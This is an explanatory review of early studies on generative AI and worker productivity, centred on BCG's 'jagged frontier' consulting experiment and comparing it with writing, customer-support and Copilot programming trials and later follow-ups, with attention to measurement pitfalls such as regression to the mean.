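# The BCG "jagged frontier" experiment and the early studies of generative AI and productivity

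## What did the BCG study and its three contemporaries test, and what did they find?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to a written request. Text generators use large language models, which learn to predict the next word from very large collections of writing. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on such a model, in November 2022. By the following spring, economists and management scholars were publishing studies that measured how much faster workers finish tasks with AI tools and whether the results are better.

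Four early studies measured how generative AI affects productivity. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, timed freelance programmers. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave ChatGPT to professionals doing short writing tasks. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed customer-support agents at a large software firm. The fourth study took place at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consulting firm. Its final version is Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly, even where people find both equally hard.

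### How the researchers measured a gain

Three of the four studies are randomized experiments. The researchers chose at random who received the tool, so that people with and without it would be similar on average in skill, motivation and everything else. A later difference between the groups then reflects the effect of the tool and some chance variation, which matters more when the groups are small.

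The study of support agents relies mainly on a staggered rollout, in which a company gives workers a tool at different dates and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The evidence comes from real work over many months, which a short experiment cannot offer. But because the company picks the dates, the researchers have to assume that early and late adopters would have changed in similar ways if nobody had received the tool.

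The studies also report speed in two ways. A time saving is the percentage fall in the time a task takes, and an output gain is the percentage rise in work done per hour. If a tool cuts the time for a task by a share *s*, the output gain is *s* / (1 − *s*). For example, a writer who finishes a 60-minute report in 36 minutes saves 40% of the time, and the output gain is 67% because 60 / 36 is about 1.67. Conversely, an output gain *g* corresponds to a time saving of *g* / (1 + *g*). The two figures are close for small effects (a 10% saving is an 11% gain), but a 50% saving doubles output per hour. Authors often use "faster" for either one, which makes the published figures easy to misread.

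### The BCG experiment

BCG ran its experiment in May and June 2023. Of the 852 consultants who answered an enrollment survey, 758 completed the study, about 7% of the firm's consultants at the individual-contributor level. They were mostly early in their careers, and each set aside five hours. The researchers assigned them at random to one of two arms, balancing the groups by gender, location, time at the firm, openness to innovation and native language. In one arm, 385 people developed a new product, while in the other, 373 worked on a business case designed so that GPT-4's output would be misleading unless the user guided it closely.

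In both arms, the consultants first completed a baseline task without AI, which the researchers used to measure each person's skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: no AI, access to GPT-4, or access to GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write good prompts. GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and the consultants used it through a company platform that worked like ChatGPT and logged every exchange. The overview consisted of videos and documents and took about 30 minutes, according to BCG's own account of the study.

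Participants in the product arm had 30 minutes to invent a drink as the baseline task. For the main task, they had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions about developing a shoe. They had to propose at least ten ideas for a neglected market or sport, choose one, describe a prototype, divide the footwear market into segments, write slogans, plan a focus group, and draft a memo to employees and copy for a press release. For the last question, they had to outline a 2,500-word article on the whole process. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the sequence matched the company's own, except for a check against existing product lines.

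The researchers called this work "inside the frontier", meaning that they expected GPT-4 to help with it. They had tested the questions beforehand to make sure that simple prompts produced useful answers, so the results measure the gain on work already known to suit the model.

Consultants who took part in earnest received recognition that counts toward their annual bonus. The top 20% also had their performance reported to their supervisors, and according to the 2026 article, the bottom 5% lost the recognition. Consultants received no reward for working faster. A senior head of office told the researchers that BCG does not count the hours spent on work delivered on time.

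Dell'Acqua and colleagues found gains on all three measures. Without AI, people completed 82% of the 18 questions. They completed 91% with GPT-4 alone and 93% with GPT-4 and the overview. On average, AI raised completion by 12.2% relative to the control group, or roughly ten percentage points.

Participants had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so the researchers measured speed by how long people took to reach the last question, question 18. The control group took almost 84 minutes. People with GPT-4 alone got there 23 minutes sooner (27.6%), and those with GPT-4 and the overview got there 19 minutes sooner (22.5%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The average time saving of 25.1% is equivalent to about 34% more output in the same time. This may be an underestimate, because the slowest people in the control group could have run out of time before reaching the last question.

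The main outcome was the quality of the answers. Three graders from a pool of ten MBA students marked each answer from 1 to 10, without knowing who had used AI. Depending on the question, they looked for creativity, analytical thinking, good writing or persuasiveness. The control group averaged 4.4. GPT-4 raised the average mark by 29.9%, and GPT-4 with the overview by 33.9%.

### Why the quality figure fell from 40% to 32%

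Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) reported in the working paper of the same title that quality was "more than 40%" higher, and BCG used 40% in its publicity. The version published in *Organization Science* in March 2026 gives a lower average of about 32%, as does *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

The experiment is the same in both versions, with matching participant numbers, completion rates and speed results. The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and the gains based on its grades barely changed, from 18.6% and 16.8% in the 2023 version to 19% and 17.1% in the 2026 version. The human grading did change. In the 2023 version, two people graded each answer, and the graders came from both BCG and an MBA program. In the 2026 version, three MBA students graded each answer.

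Nearly the whole revision comes from higher marks for the control group, who worked without AI. Their average rises from about 4.1 to about 4.4. In both versions, people with GPT-4 and the overview average about 5.9, and people with GPT-4 alone about 5.7. Dell'Acqua and colleagues don't explain the change in the article. A change of graders is the obvious candidate, although it is not clear why new graders would mark only one group more generously.

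Percentage gains in marks out of ten are a loose measure because they depend on the starting mark. GPT-4's grades showed almost as large a gain in points as the student graders' did, but GPT-4 gave the control group a higher mark, 7.1, so its percentage gain was little more than half of theirs. Design students with experience in footwear rated the individual shoe ideas from the first question for creativity alone, and their ratings showed gains of 14% with the overview and 11.7% without it. Three of these students then marked all 18 questions, and their marks imply gains of 39% and 36%. Every panel preferred the work done with AI, but the margin varied considerably with the graders and their criteria.

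Much of that better work was GPT-4's own text. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues noted that the overview led people to paste in more of the model's output, and that people who kept more of it got higher marks. BCG reported that answers ranked about 17 percentile points lower in quality for each 10% they departed from GPT-4's draft. This is a correlation, since participants chose how much to edit. Ideas from people who used GPT-4 were also 41% less diverse by BCG's measure.

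BCG hosted the study, designed the experiment with advice from academics at Harvard, Wharton, Warwick and MIT, and collected the data, which the academics analyzed. Three of the nine authors, Saran Rajendran, Lisa Krayer and François Candelon, worked at BCG at the time. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, who led the analysis with Fabrizio Dell’Acqua, disclosed in the working paper that he advised BCG on AI strategy. Harvard Business School provided funding.

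### Short documents, with and without ChatGPT

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, two economists at MIT, ran their experiment without a partner company. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, an online survey platform, in January and February 2023, and published their results in *Science* later that year. The participants were managers, marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts and human resource staff. Each wrote two short pieces of the kind their job might call for, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, each taking 20 to 30 minutes.

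Between the first and second pieces, half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. To give both groups the same sign-up task, the other half signed up for a document editor, which few of them later used. Participants received $10, plus up to $14 more depending on the quality of their work. Three experienced people from the same occupations graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. The graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44 between any two.

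The control group took 27 minutes over the second piece. The group with ChatGPT took about 11 minutes (40%) less, and its marks were 18% higher. Noy and Zhang regard these figures as lower bounds on the tool's effect on its users, because a fifth of the treatment group didn't use ChatGPT and between 10% and 20% of the control group did. In a smaller group that had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each piece, marks rose by a similar amount, but the group was so small that the result could be due to chance.

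In this study too, people mostly submitted what the model wrote. A third of the treatment group reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who did edit were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting the text in. People who used ChatGPT got no better marks than raw ChatGPT output. Two months later, 42% of the treatment group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the control group.

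### Support agents over many months

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of MIT studied people doing their ordinary jobs. They worked with a company that sells AI software for customer support and obtained data from one of its clients, a Fortune 500 firm whose agents answer technical questions from small businesses by chat. The data cover 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, and about 3 million chats. The researchers observed 1,636 of the agents after they gained access to AI.

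The tool was built on GPT-3, an older model than the one behind ChatGPT. It was trained further on the firm's conversations, with extra weight on those of its best agents. It suggested replies to agents and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions, which customers did not see.

Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and the following winter. Agents first needed a three-hour training session, which only two trainers gave, and both had other duties. The firm had also capped its budget for the tool. Managers spread the sessions within each team so that service would not suffer. Colleagues in the same office therefore started on different dates, largely for scheduling reasons.

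The scheduling was not random, though, and the raw numbers show it. Agents who never received the tool resolved 1.7 chats per hour. Agents who did receive it had resolved 2.0 before it arrived and 2.5 afterwards, so they were better to start with. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the equation

*y*ᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β·AIᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

in which *y* is the number of chats agent *i* resolves per hour in month *t*. The term δ absorbs whatever affects everyone in a given month, such as tax season. The term α absorbs the lasting differences between agents, X stands for time in the job, and ε is what remains unexplained. The effect of the tool is β. With controls for month and location alone, β comes to 0.47 chats per hour, or 23.9%. Once each agent serves as their own point of comparison and time in the job is accounted for, it falls to 0.30, or 15.2%. So more than a third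 of the first estimate came from differences in who got the tool and how long they had been in the job.

The 15% gain is in output. Chats became only 8.5% shorter, and the rest of the gain came largely from agents handling more chats at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed. The firm had run a small randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. The researchers found similar effects, but they had no record of who was in the control group and had to compare the treated agents with everyone else. In the first version of the paper, from April 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported a 14% gain among 5,179 agents. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in 2025.

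### One web server in JavaScript

The programming experiment is the smallest of the four and has the largest result. Sida Peng of Microsoft Research, Eirini Kalliamvakou and Peter Cihon of GitHub, and Mert Demirer of MIT tested Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, makes Copilot, which ran on Codex, an OpenAI model for code. The experiment took place in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale.

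The team hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a simple HTTP server (a program that answers requests for web pages) in JavaScript. The team timed each programmer until the code first passed twelve automatic tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

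Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a time saving of 55.8%. With only 70 finishers, the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, which is equivalent to doing between 1.27 and about nine times as much work per hour. The comparison leaves out the 25 people who did not finish. More of them came from the control group, so the two groups of finishers may differ in more than their access to Copilot. Peng and colleagues did not assess code quality beyond the tests.

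*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* describes the 55.8% as an increase in productivity and compares it with the participants' own estimate of 35%. But 55.8% is the reduction in time taken, which is equivalent to a 126% increase in output per hour.

### The four speed results in the same units

The gains, all converted to output per hour, range from 15% to 126% and do not track how strong the model was. Consultants with GPT-4 gained less speed than freelancers with Codex. Incentives probably explain part of this, because the freelancers lost money with every half hour that passed and the consultants had no reason to hurry. The choice of tasks also matters. In the three experiments, researchers chose the tasks and timed people only on those. The support agents handled whatever customers asked, including questions for which the tool had no suggestions, and had the smallest gain. The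 table shows the figure each team measured beside its equivalent in the other unit.

| Study | Work and AI model | Time saving | Output gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | 17 of 18 shoe-product questions, GPT-4 | 25% (measured) | 34% |
| Noy and Zhang | One short professional document, GPT-3.5 | 40% (measured) | 67% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer-support chats, GPT-3 | 13% | 15% (measured) |
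| Peng and colleagues | One JavaScript server, Codex | 56% (measured) | 126% |

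## Did AI help weaker workers more than stronger ones?

In each of the four studies, some workers gained far more than others. Researchers usually cite the studies as showing that AI helped weaker workers most and narrowed the gap between them and their stronger colleagues, an effect called skill leveling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for instance, list the other three studies beside their own as evidence that generative AI "compresses the productivity distribution". This would be a reversal, because earlier waves of computing had mostly favored more skilled and better educated workers.

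The four teams ranked workers in different ways. Noy and Zhang used the grade on one short document, and the BCG team used the marks on one half-hour exercise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had three months of performance records for each agent. Peng and colleagues had only background facts such as years of experience.

The choice matters because of regression to the mean. People who score unusually low or high once tend to score nearer the average next time, because any single score is partly luck. Low scorers' improvement after they are given AI can therefore look like skill leveling even if the AI helps everyone equally. To rule this out, researchers need to know how low and high scorers without AI did on the same two tasks.

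### Professional writers

In Noy and Zhang's control group, people who scored one point higher on the first document scored 0.41 points higher on the second, on average. Those who started two points below average were therefore only about 0.8 points below average on the second document, even without ChatGPT. In the group with access to ChatGPT, people who scored one point higher on the first document scored only 0.14 points higher on the second, on average.

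The difference between the two slopes is 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.405. Regression to the mean can't explain it, because random assignment exposes both groups to the same amount of luck. ChatGPT weakened the link between a person's first and second grades by about two-thirds.

The gap in quality narrowed because people with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on the seven-point scale, while people with high grades stayed about level. Both groups saved around ten minutes with ChatGPT, so it did not narrow the gap in speed.

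Participants' habit of submitting ChatGPT's text nearly unedited explains much of the result. Anyone who does this submits work of about the same quality, whatever their own ability. Weak writers therefore gain a lot, good writers gain little, and anyone who would have written something better alone does worse. The weaker writers did not necessarily learn anything, and the experiment had no third document to show how they would write without the tool afterward.

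### Support agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could rank people more reliably and follow them for longer. They combined each agent's speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction into an index, ranked agents within each employer, and averaged the ranks over three months. They then split the agents into fifths by their average rank just before the tool arrived.

With the tool, the weakest fifth resolved 0.5 more chats per hour, a gain of 36%. The strongest fifth showed no significant change. They handled slightly more chats per hour, but the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction both fell a little. The researchers suggest that the tool may have distracted the best agents, or led them to accept adequate replies when they could have written better ones.

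Newer agents also gained more than experienced ones. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 chats per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. The team held skill or tenure constant when estimating the effect of the other, so neither result simply reflects the other. In the 2023 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped novice and low-skilled agents and reported a 34% gain for them.

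Averaging over three months removes some of the luck from the rankings. The researchers also plotted raw output for the bottom, middle and top thirds of agents before and after the tool arrived. If regression to the mean explained the pattern, output in the top third should have fallen, but it rose in all three groups. However, the plot covers only agents who received the tool, so it can't show how low-ranked agents without it did over the same months. The tenure result is less vulnerable to regression to the mean, because luck doesn't change how long someone has been in a job.

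The agents' learning curves also show the benefit to newcomers. New agents started at about 1.8 chats per hour. Those who never received the tool needed eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start got there in two months and passed 3 after five months. Agents who received the tool in their fifth month had until then improved at the same rate as those who never got it. They improved faster afterwards, and faster improvement beforehand can't explain that gain.

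### How the tool passed on good habits

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the tool spread the practices of the best agents, whose conversations counted for more in its training. For example, top agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, which saves them from solving the wrong problem. Such habits are hard to teach. Managers coached each agent once a week, could review only a few conversations, and often just pointed to a poor metric, such as a long handling time. The tool gave novices specific suggestions in the middle of a chat, while the suggestions it gave top agents mostly matched what they already did.

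Two findings fit this account. After the tool arrived, weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Agents who followed the tool's suggestions more closely also gained more. The fifth who followed them least in their first month gained about 10%, while the fifth who followed them most gained close to 25%. Agents chose how closely to follow the tool, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap.

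The time saved also varied with the type of problem. Chats became about 10% shorter for the most common topics, payroll and account access, 14% shorter for moderately rare topics, and 11% shorter for the rarest. Agents had less practice with the moderately rare problems, but the tool still had enough past conversations to learn from.

Software outages let the researchers test whether novices improved only while using the tool, because agents then had to answer without suggestions. During outages, agents who had been using the tool finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they received it. The improvement was small when an outage came one month after agents got the tool and larger after three months, as one would expect if they were learning. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. In *The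 Economics of Generative AI*, a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the same team argues that the tool did not deskill the workforce.

The outage evidence is suggestive at best. Outages were rare, and the estimates are noisy. Agents also saved more time during outages than the 10% to 15% the team found when the tool was working, which is hard to explain by learning alone. The researchers acknowledge that agents may have received different kinds of questions during outages.

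They also raise a longer-term worry. The best agents came to follow the suggestions as readily as everyone else, even though the quality of their own work slipped slightly. If they write fewer original replies, later versions of the tool will have fewer good examples to learn from. The team saw no sign of this during the study, since agents who joined later gained as much in their first month as those who joined early. Bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, but the researchers had no data on individual pay, so the study doesn't show whether weaker agents' gains led to higher earnings.

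### Consultants

In the BCG working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues split the consultants who used AI in half by their scores on the baseline task, the drink exercise. Between that exercise and the shoe exercise, scores rose by 43% in the bottom half and 17% in the top half. The bottom half were weaker only in comparison with other consultants at BCG, which hires about 1% of its applicants.

Both percentages compare AI users with their own earlier scores. Neither the working paper nor the main text of the 2026 article gives the same comparison for the control group, so readers can't tell how much the bottom half would have caught up without AI. In the 2026 version, Dell'Acqua and colleagues still conclude that the bottom half benefited most, but they dropped the two percentages from the abstract.

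The missing comparison matters a lot because scores on the drink exercise poorly predicted scores on the shoe exercise. Across all 385 people in the working paper's analysis, with and without AI, an extra mark on the drink exercise predicted only 0.16 extra marks on the shoe exercise. A link that weak produces strong regression to the mean.

A made-up example shows how much. Suppose that the bottom half averaged 4 on the drink exercise and the top half averaged 5, and that GPT-4 then added the same number of marks to everyone's work. The halves would differ by only 0.16 marks on the shoe exercise. AI users in the working paper averaged about 5.75 on it, which gives these results:

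| | Drink exercise (invented) | Shoe exercise, if GPT-4 helped everyone equally | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 4.00 | 5.67 | 42% |
| Top half | 5.00 | 5.83 | 17% |

The apparent gains in this example almost exactly match those in the working paper, even though AI did nothing here to narrow the skill gap. The real gap between the halves may have been different, and AI may still have narrowed it, but the example shows that the 43% and 17% gains alone are not evidence that it did.

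A regression that lets the effect of AI vary with skill would settle the matter:

*y* = α + β·AI + γ·*b* + δ·(AI × *b*) + ε

Here *y* is the mark on the main task and *b* is the mark on the baseline task. AI equals 1 for people who used it and 0 for the others, and ε is the unexplained part, as before. The coefficient γ measures how closely the two marks are linked without AI, and δ measures how AI changes that link. Skill leveling means δ is negative. Noy and Zhang in effect estimated this equation and found γ = 0.41 and δ = −0.27. The regressions in both BCG papers include the baseline mark but leave out the δ term, which amounts to assuming AI helps everyone by the same number of marks.

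If AI had helped weaker consultants catch up with stronger ones, their marks should have been closer together, though this is only a rough check. In the 2026 article, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.45 for the control group, 0.61 for people with GPT-4 alone and 0.52 for those who also had the overview of prompting. Marks were, if anything, more spread out with AI. But average marks were also higher, and as a share of the average the spread is similar in all three groups, at about 10%, 11% and 9%. These figures don't rule out leveling, because GPT-4 may have reduced the differences due to skill while adding new ones, for instance in how much of its text people kept.

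### Programmers

Peng and colleagues had no record of how well anyone programmed before the experiment, so they looked at background characteristics. Copilot saved programmers about eight minutes less for each extra year of experience. This suggests that it helped weaker programmers more, if experience is a fair stand-in for skill. But the p-value is 0.063, so if experience made no difference, a link at least this strong would turn up by chance about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff.

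Income, another possible sign of skill, made no difference (p = 0.98). Programmers who coded for more hours a day gained more, and so did those aged 25 to 44, though neither trait clearly marks a weaker programmer. The team tested eight characteristics on only 70 people, so one or two could easily look significant by chance. Peng and colleagues say that less experienced programmers benefit more, but that further studies would have to confirm this.

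### Cases where stronger people gained more

Other experiments from the same period found different patterns in who gains, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues discuss two of them. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2024) tested how AI affected students' performance on law school exams. Students at the bottom of the class improved enormously, while those at the top did worse with AI than without it. The gap narrowed from both ends, as the *a* − *s* formula predicts when strong students rely on a model weaker than they are.

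*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) found the opposite pattern among small business owners in Kenya. AI had no overall effect on their performance. Owners who were already doing well benefited from its advice, while those who were doing badly tended to do worse when they followed it.

Roldán reports another exception in *When generative AI increases inequality*, a study of a university debate competition. Organizers chose students at random to prepare with ChatGPT for a series of one-on-one debates. More skilled debaters gained significantly more from it than less skilled ones.

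The two sets of results differ in how much work remained after the AI had answered. A press release or a reply to a customer is nearly finished when the model has written it, so a weak writer can submit something close to the model's standard. A business owner still has to judge whether the advice is sound and then carry it out, and a debater has to argue in person against an opponent, so their own ability still affects the outcome. This explanation fits the results, but the studies also differ in country, task and type of participant, and any of these could matter.

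Skill leveling therefore seems to happen in certain kinds of work rather than being a general effect of generative AI. The evidence is good for short, generic documents and for customer support. The two early studies of consulting and programming don't settle whether it happens there.

### Unequal use of the tools

Even where AI helps weaker workers most, it narrows the gap only if they use it. Most people in the experiments did. Of the BCG consultants offered GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once. In Noy and Zhang's treatment group, people's choice to use ChatGPT was unrelated to their salary, time in the occupation or grade on the first task.

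Where use is voluntary, early users of the tools are disproportionately men and people who are confident with technology. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite several studies of this uneven adoption, including Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers*. They warn that the gains from early use can widen existing gaps in skill and between men and women.

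A group's average gain is the share of its members who use the tool multiplied by the average gain per user. Suppose a tool raises output by 36% for weaker workers who use it and 10% for stronger ones, but only a fifth of the weaker workers use it, compared with four-fifths of the stronger. The weaker group then gains 7.2% on average and the stronger group 8%, so the gap between them widens even though the tool helps each weaker user more.

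Employers can change some of the reasons workers don't use AI. Two weeks after their experiment, Noy and Zhang asked participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work why. About a third said it was no use in their job. Another third didn't know about it or had no account, and the rest said that their workplace didn't allow it or that it was usually unavailable during the day. At the support firm, which trained its agents and built the tool into their work, agents with more than a year in the job at first followed 30% of the tool's suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. The difference disappeared within five months.

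## Why did the BCG study find harm where the others found almost none?

The BCG study found harm mainly because BCG and the researchers built a task on which GPT-4 would mislead people, and none of the other teams did. Consultants who used GPT-4 on that task, in the second arm of the experiment, gave far more wrong answers than those who worked without it. Noy and Zhang found that average quality rose with AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it hardly changed, apart from a slight decline among the best support agents. Peng and colleagues did not study the quality of the code.

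### The brand case

The 373 consultants in this arm advised the chief executive of a fictional company. In the baseline task, they used financial data and interviews to judge which sales channel could grow most. In the main task, they did the same for the company's brands, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had to recommend one brand and suggest how to improve it.

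Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked with BCG to adapt the task from the kind of business case the firm uses in job interviews. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but details in the accompanying interviews changed what the numbers meant. Someone who read both carefully could find the right brand, but GPT-4 tended to pick a wrong one even when it had the interviews too.

BCG consultants marked each recommendation right or wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of people were right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview of prompting. The average for the two AI groups was 19 percentage points lower than for the group without AI. The article's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but 19 points is about 23% of 84.5%. The share of wrong answers was more than twice as high with AI, at about 35% compared with 16%.

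The overview was meant to help, but the people who had it did worst. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p is between 0.08 and 0.10). If it is real, one explanation is that the overview encouraged people to rely on GPT-4's text, as it did in the product arm.

AI users were also faster. People in this arm could move on as soon as they finished. The control group took nearly 38 minutes, while those with GPT-4 alone took 18% less time and those who also got the overview took 30% less. A firm that measured only speed would have counted the brand case as a success.

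Reading the answers would not have helped much either. BCG consultants from outside the experiment and business school students rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, from 1 to 10, without knowing which brand was correct. The control group averaged 5.9. The average was 18% higher with GPT-4 alone and 25% higher with GPT-4 and the overview.

GPT-4 also made wrong answers more coherent. In the control group, people who chose the wrong brand averaged 5.3 for coherence and those who chose the right one averaged 6.0. GPT-4 added between 1.4 and 1.8 points to wrong answers, bringing them to about 7, so a wrong answer written with AI typically scored higher than a right answer written without it. The comparison is rough because only about 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand.

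### What the other studies could not detect

The researchers picked the brand case because GPT-4 failed at it, so the finding is how many people went along with its wrong answer. Most did not, but the group with GPT-4 alone gave about a sixth fewer correct answers than the control group's results would predict, and the group with GPT-4 and the overview gave nearly 30% fewer.

People had little chance to make this kind of mistake in Noy and Zhang's writing tasks, and graders had little chance to notice one. The tasks did not call for precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, according to MIT News' *Study Finds ChatGPT Boosts Worker Productivity for Some Writing Tasks*. The instructions were explicit, and the researchers did not think it feasible to hire fact-checkers. Noy told MIT News that the time savings may be smaller in real work, where people have to check facts and write their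 own prompts. The lack of fact-checking matters because AI can raise a grade for good writing while the content gets worse, as the coherence marks in the BCG study show.

Peng and colleagues called their programming task "routine" in the job posting and a "toy" in the instructions. The program only had to read a request as a piece of text and return the right text in reply, without handling any network traffic. Programmers could see the twelve tests and run them as often as they liked, so a bad suggestion from Copilot would usually fail a test and waste a few minutes.

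*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, argues that this kind of checking matters more than a task's difficulty. AI does well and its errors do limited damage when a programmer can run a test, but errors tend to go unnoticed when there is no test. The brand case had a right answer, but the consultants had no test to show whether they had found it.

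The support agents dealt with real customers, so bad suggestions could have done harm. But the questions all concerned one firm's products, and the tool was trained on that firm's past chats. Bad advice would have shown up as unsolved problems or unhappy customers, but neither the resolution rate nor customer satisfaction changed much. Of the four studies, this is the best evidence that AI can speed up ordinary work without hidden damage, though only for a narrow range of questions.

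### How much one task can show

The BCG study's evidence of harm comes from one task and one model, GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. The researchers tested and revised both sets of tasks several times until each was on the intended side of the frontier, so we can't infer from the results how common tasks like the brand case are in consulting.

The idea of a jagged frontier also came after the plan for the experiment. Dell'Acqua and colleagues preregistered the study by publicly filing their design, outcome measures and main analyses in advance, but they did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. The team set out to measure effects on speed and correctness, and the frontier is an interpretation of those effects. Two sets of tasks are too few to show the shape of a boundary. The researchers designed the two sets to be similarly complex, but if the brand case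 was harder for everyone, a smooth boundary could have produced the same results.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that having only one such task is a limitation, but reply that one is enough to do serious damage if people rely too heavily on AI. Real projects mix tasks that suit the model with tasks that don't, and workers can't easily tell which is which. The consultants knew this type of case well, had a reason to do their best and were free to ignore GPT-4, yet they did worse with it. Dell'Acqua had called such over-reliance "falling asleep at the wheel" in an earlier study of recruiters.

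They also cite a review of many earlier experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found larger gains from AI when people created content than when they made decisions. This matches the contrast between the shoe exercise and the brand case.

AI can do harm on tasks like the brand case, but the total harm depends on how often such tasks come up. Suppose that one decision in twenty resembles the brand case, and that AI lowers the chance of getting it right by 19 percentage points. AI then causes about one extra wrong decision in every hundred. If half of all decisions resemble it, AI causes nearly ten. A firm might accept one extra error for a large gain in speed, unless that error is costly. The experiment gives no estimate of how often such decisions arise or how much the errors cost.

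### From a toy program to real software

Most of the larger follow-up trials have been in programming, and they suggest that the early gains shrink as the work becomes more realistic. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested 96 Google engineers on a task adapted from Peng and colleagues' to be closer to the company's daily work. The engineers used Google's own tools to add a logging service to ten existing files with 474 lines of code. AI reduced the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

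In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied programmers in their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers in 2022 and 2023, before their colleagues got it. The researchers counted pull requests, or packages of code changes submitted for review. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more per week.

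Many developers who were offered Copilot didn't try it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% had signed up after two weeks. The team therefore estimated the effect on people who took it up because of the offer:

effect per user = (difference in output between the two groups) / (difference in the share using Copilot)

For example, if the group with access produces 10% more and its share of users is 40 percentage points higher, the effect per user is 25% (10% divided by 0.4). Dividing this way also magnifies any chance difference between the groups. The standard error of the 26% estimate is 10.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

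The gain also varied by company. It was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only the Microsoft figure is clearly distinguishable from zero. Accenture had abandoned another experiment after layoffs, and including the incomplete data from that experiment lowers the overall gain to 21%. The evidence on quality is mixed. The approval rate for pull requests was about 10% higher at Microsoft, but the success rate of builds, in which code is compiled, fell by 17% at Accenture.

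This experiment found a 26% gain in output, whereas the original Copilot experiment found a 55.8% saving in time. Michels and colleagues compare these figures directly when they say that this experiment "roughly halved" the original result. Measured as output, the gains are 26% and 126%, so this experiment's is about a fifth as large. Measured as time, the savings are 21% and 56%, so the ratio is just over a third. The result is almost identical to the one at Google.

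### When experienced developers slowed down

Pull requests are an imperfect measure of output because developers can split the same work into more of them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by defining each task before deciding at random whether the developer could use AI for it. The team, from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks on large open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

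Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew the code very well. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines. The models were unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The researchers warn that AI could still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. Michels and colleagues suggest that the difference between these settings explains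 much of the disagreement between studies, but add that no study was designed to test this.

The developers' mistaken belief supports the BCG researchers' claim that people can't easily see where AI stops helping. The developers were experts doing familiar work, and even after many hours of using the tools, they misjudged whether the tools were helping or hurting.

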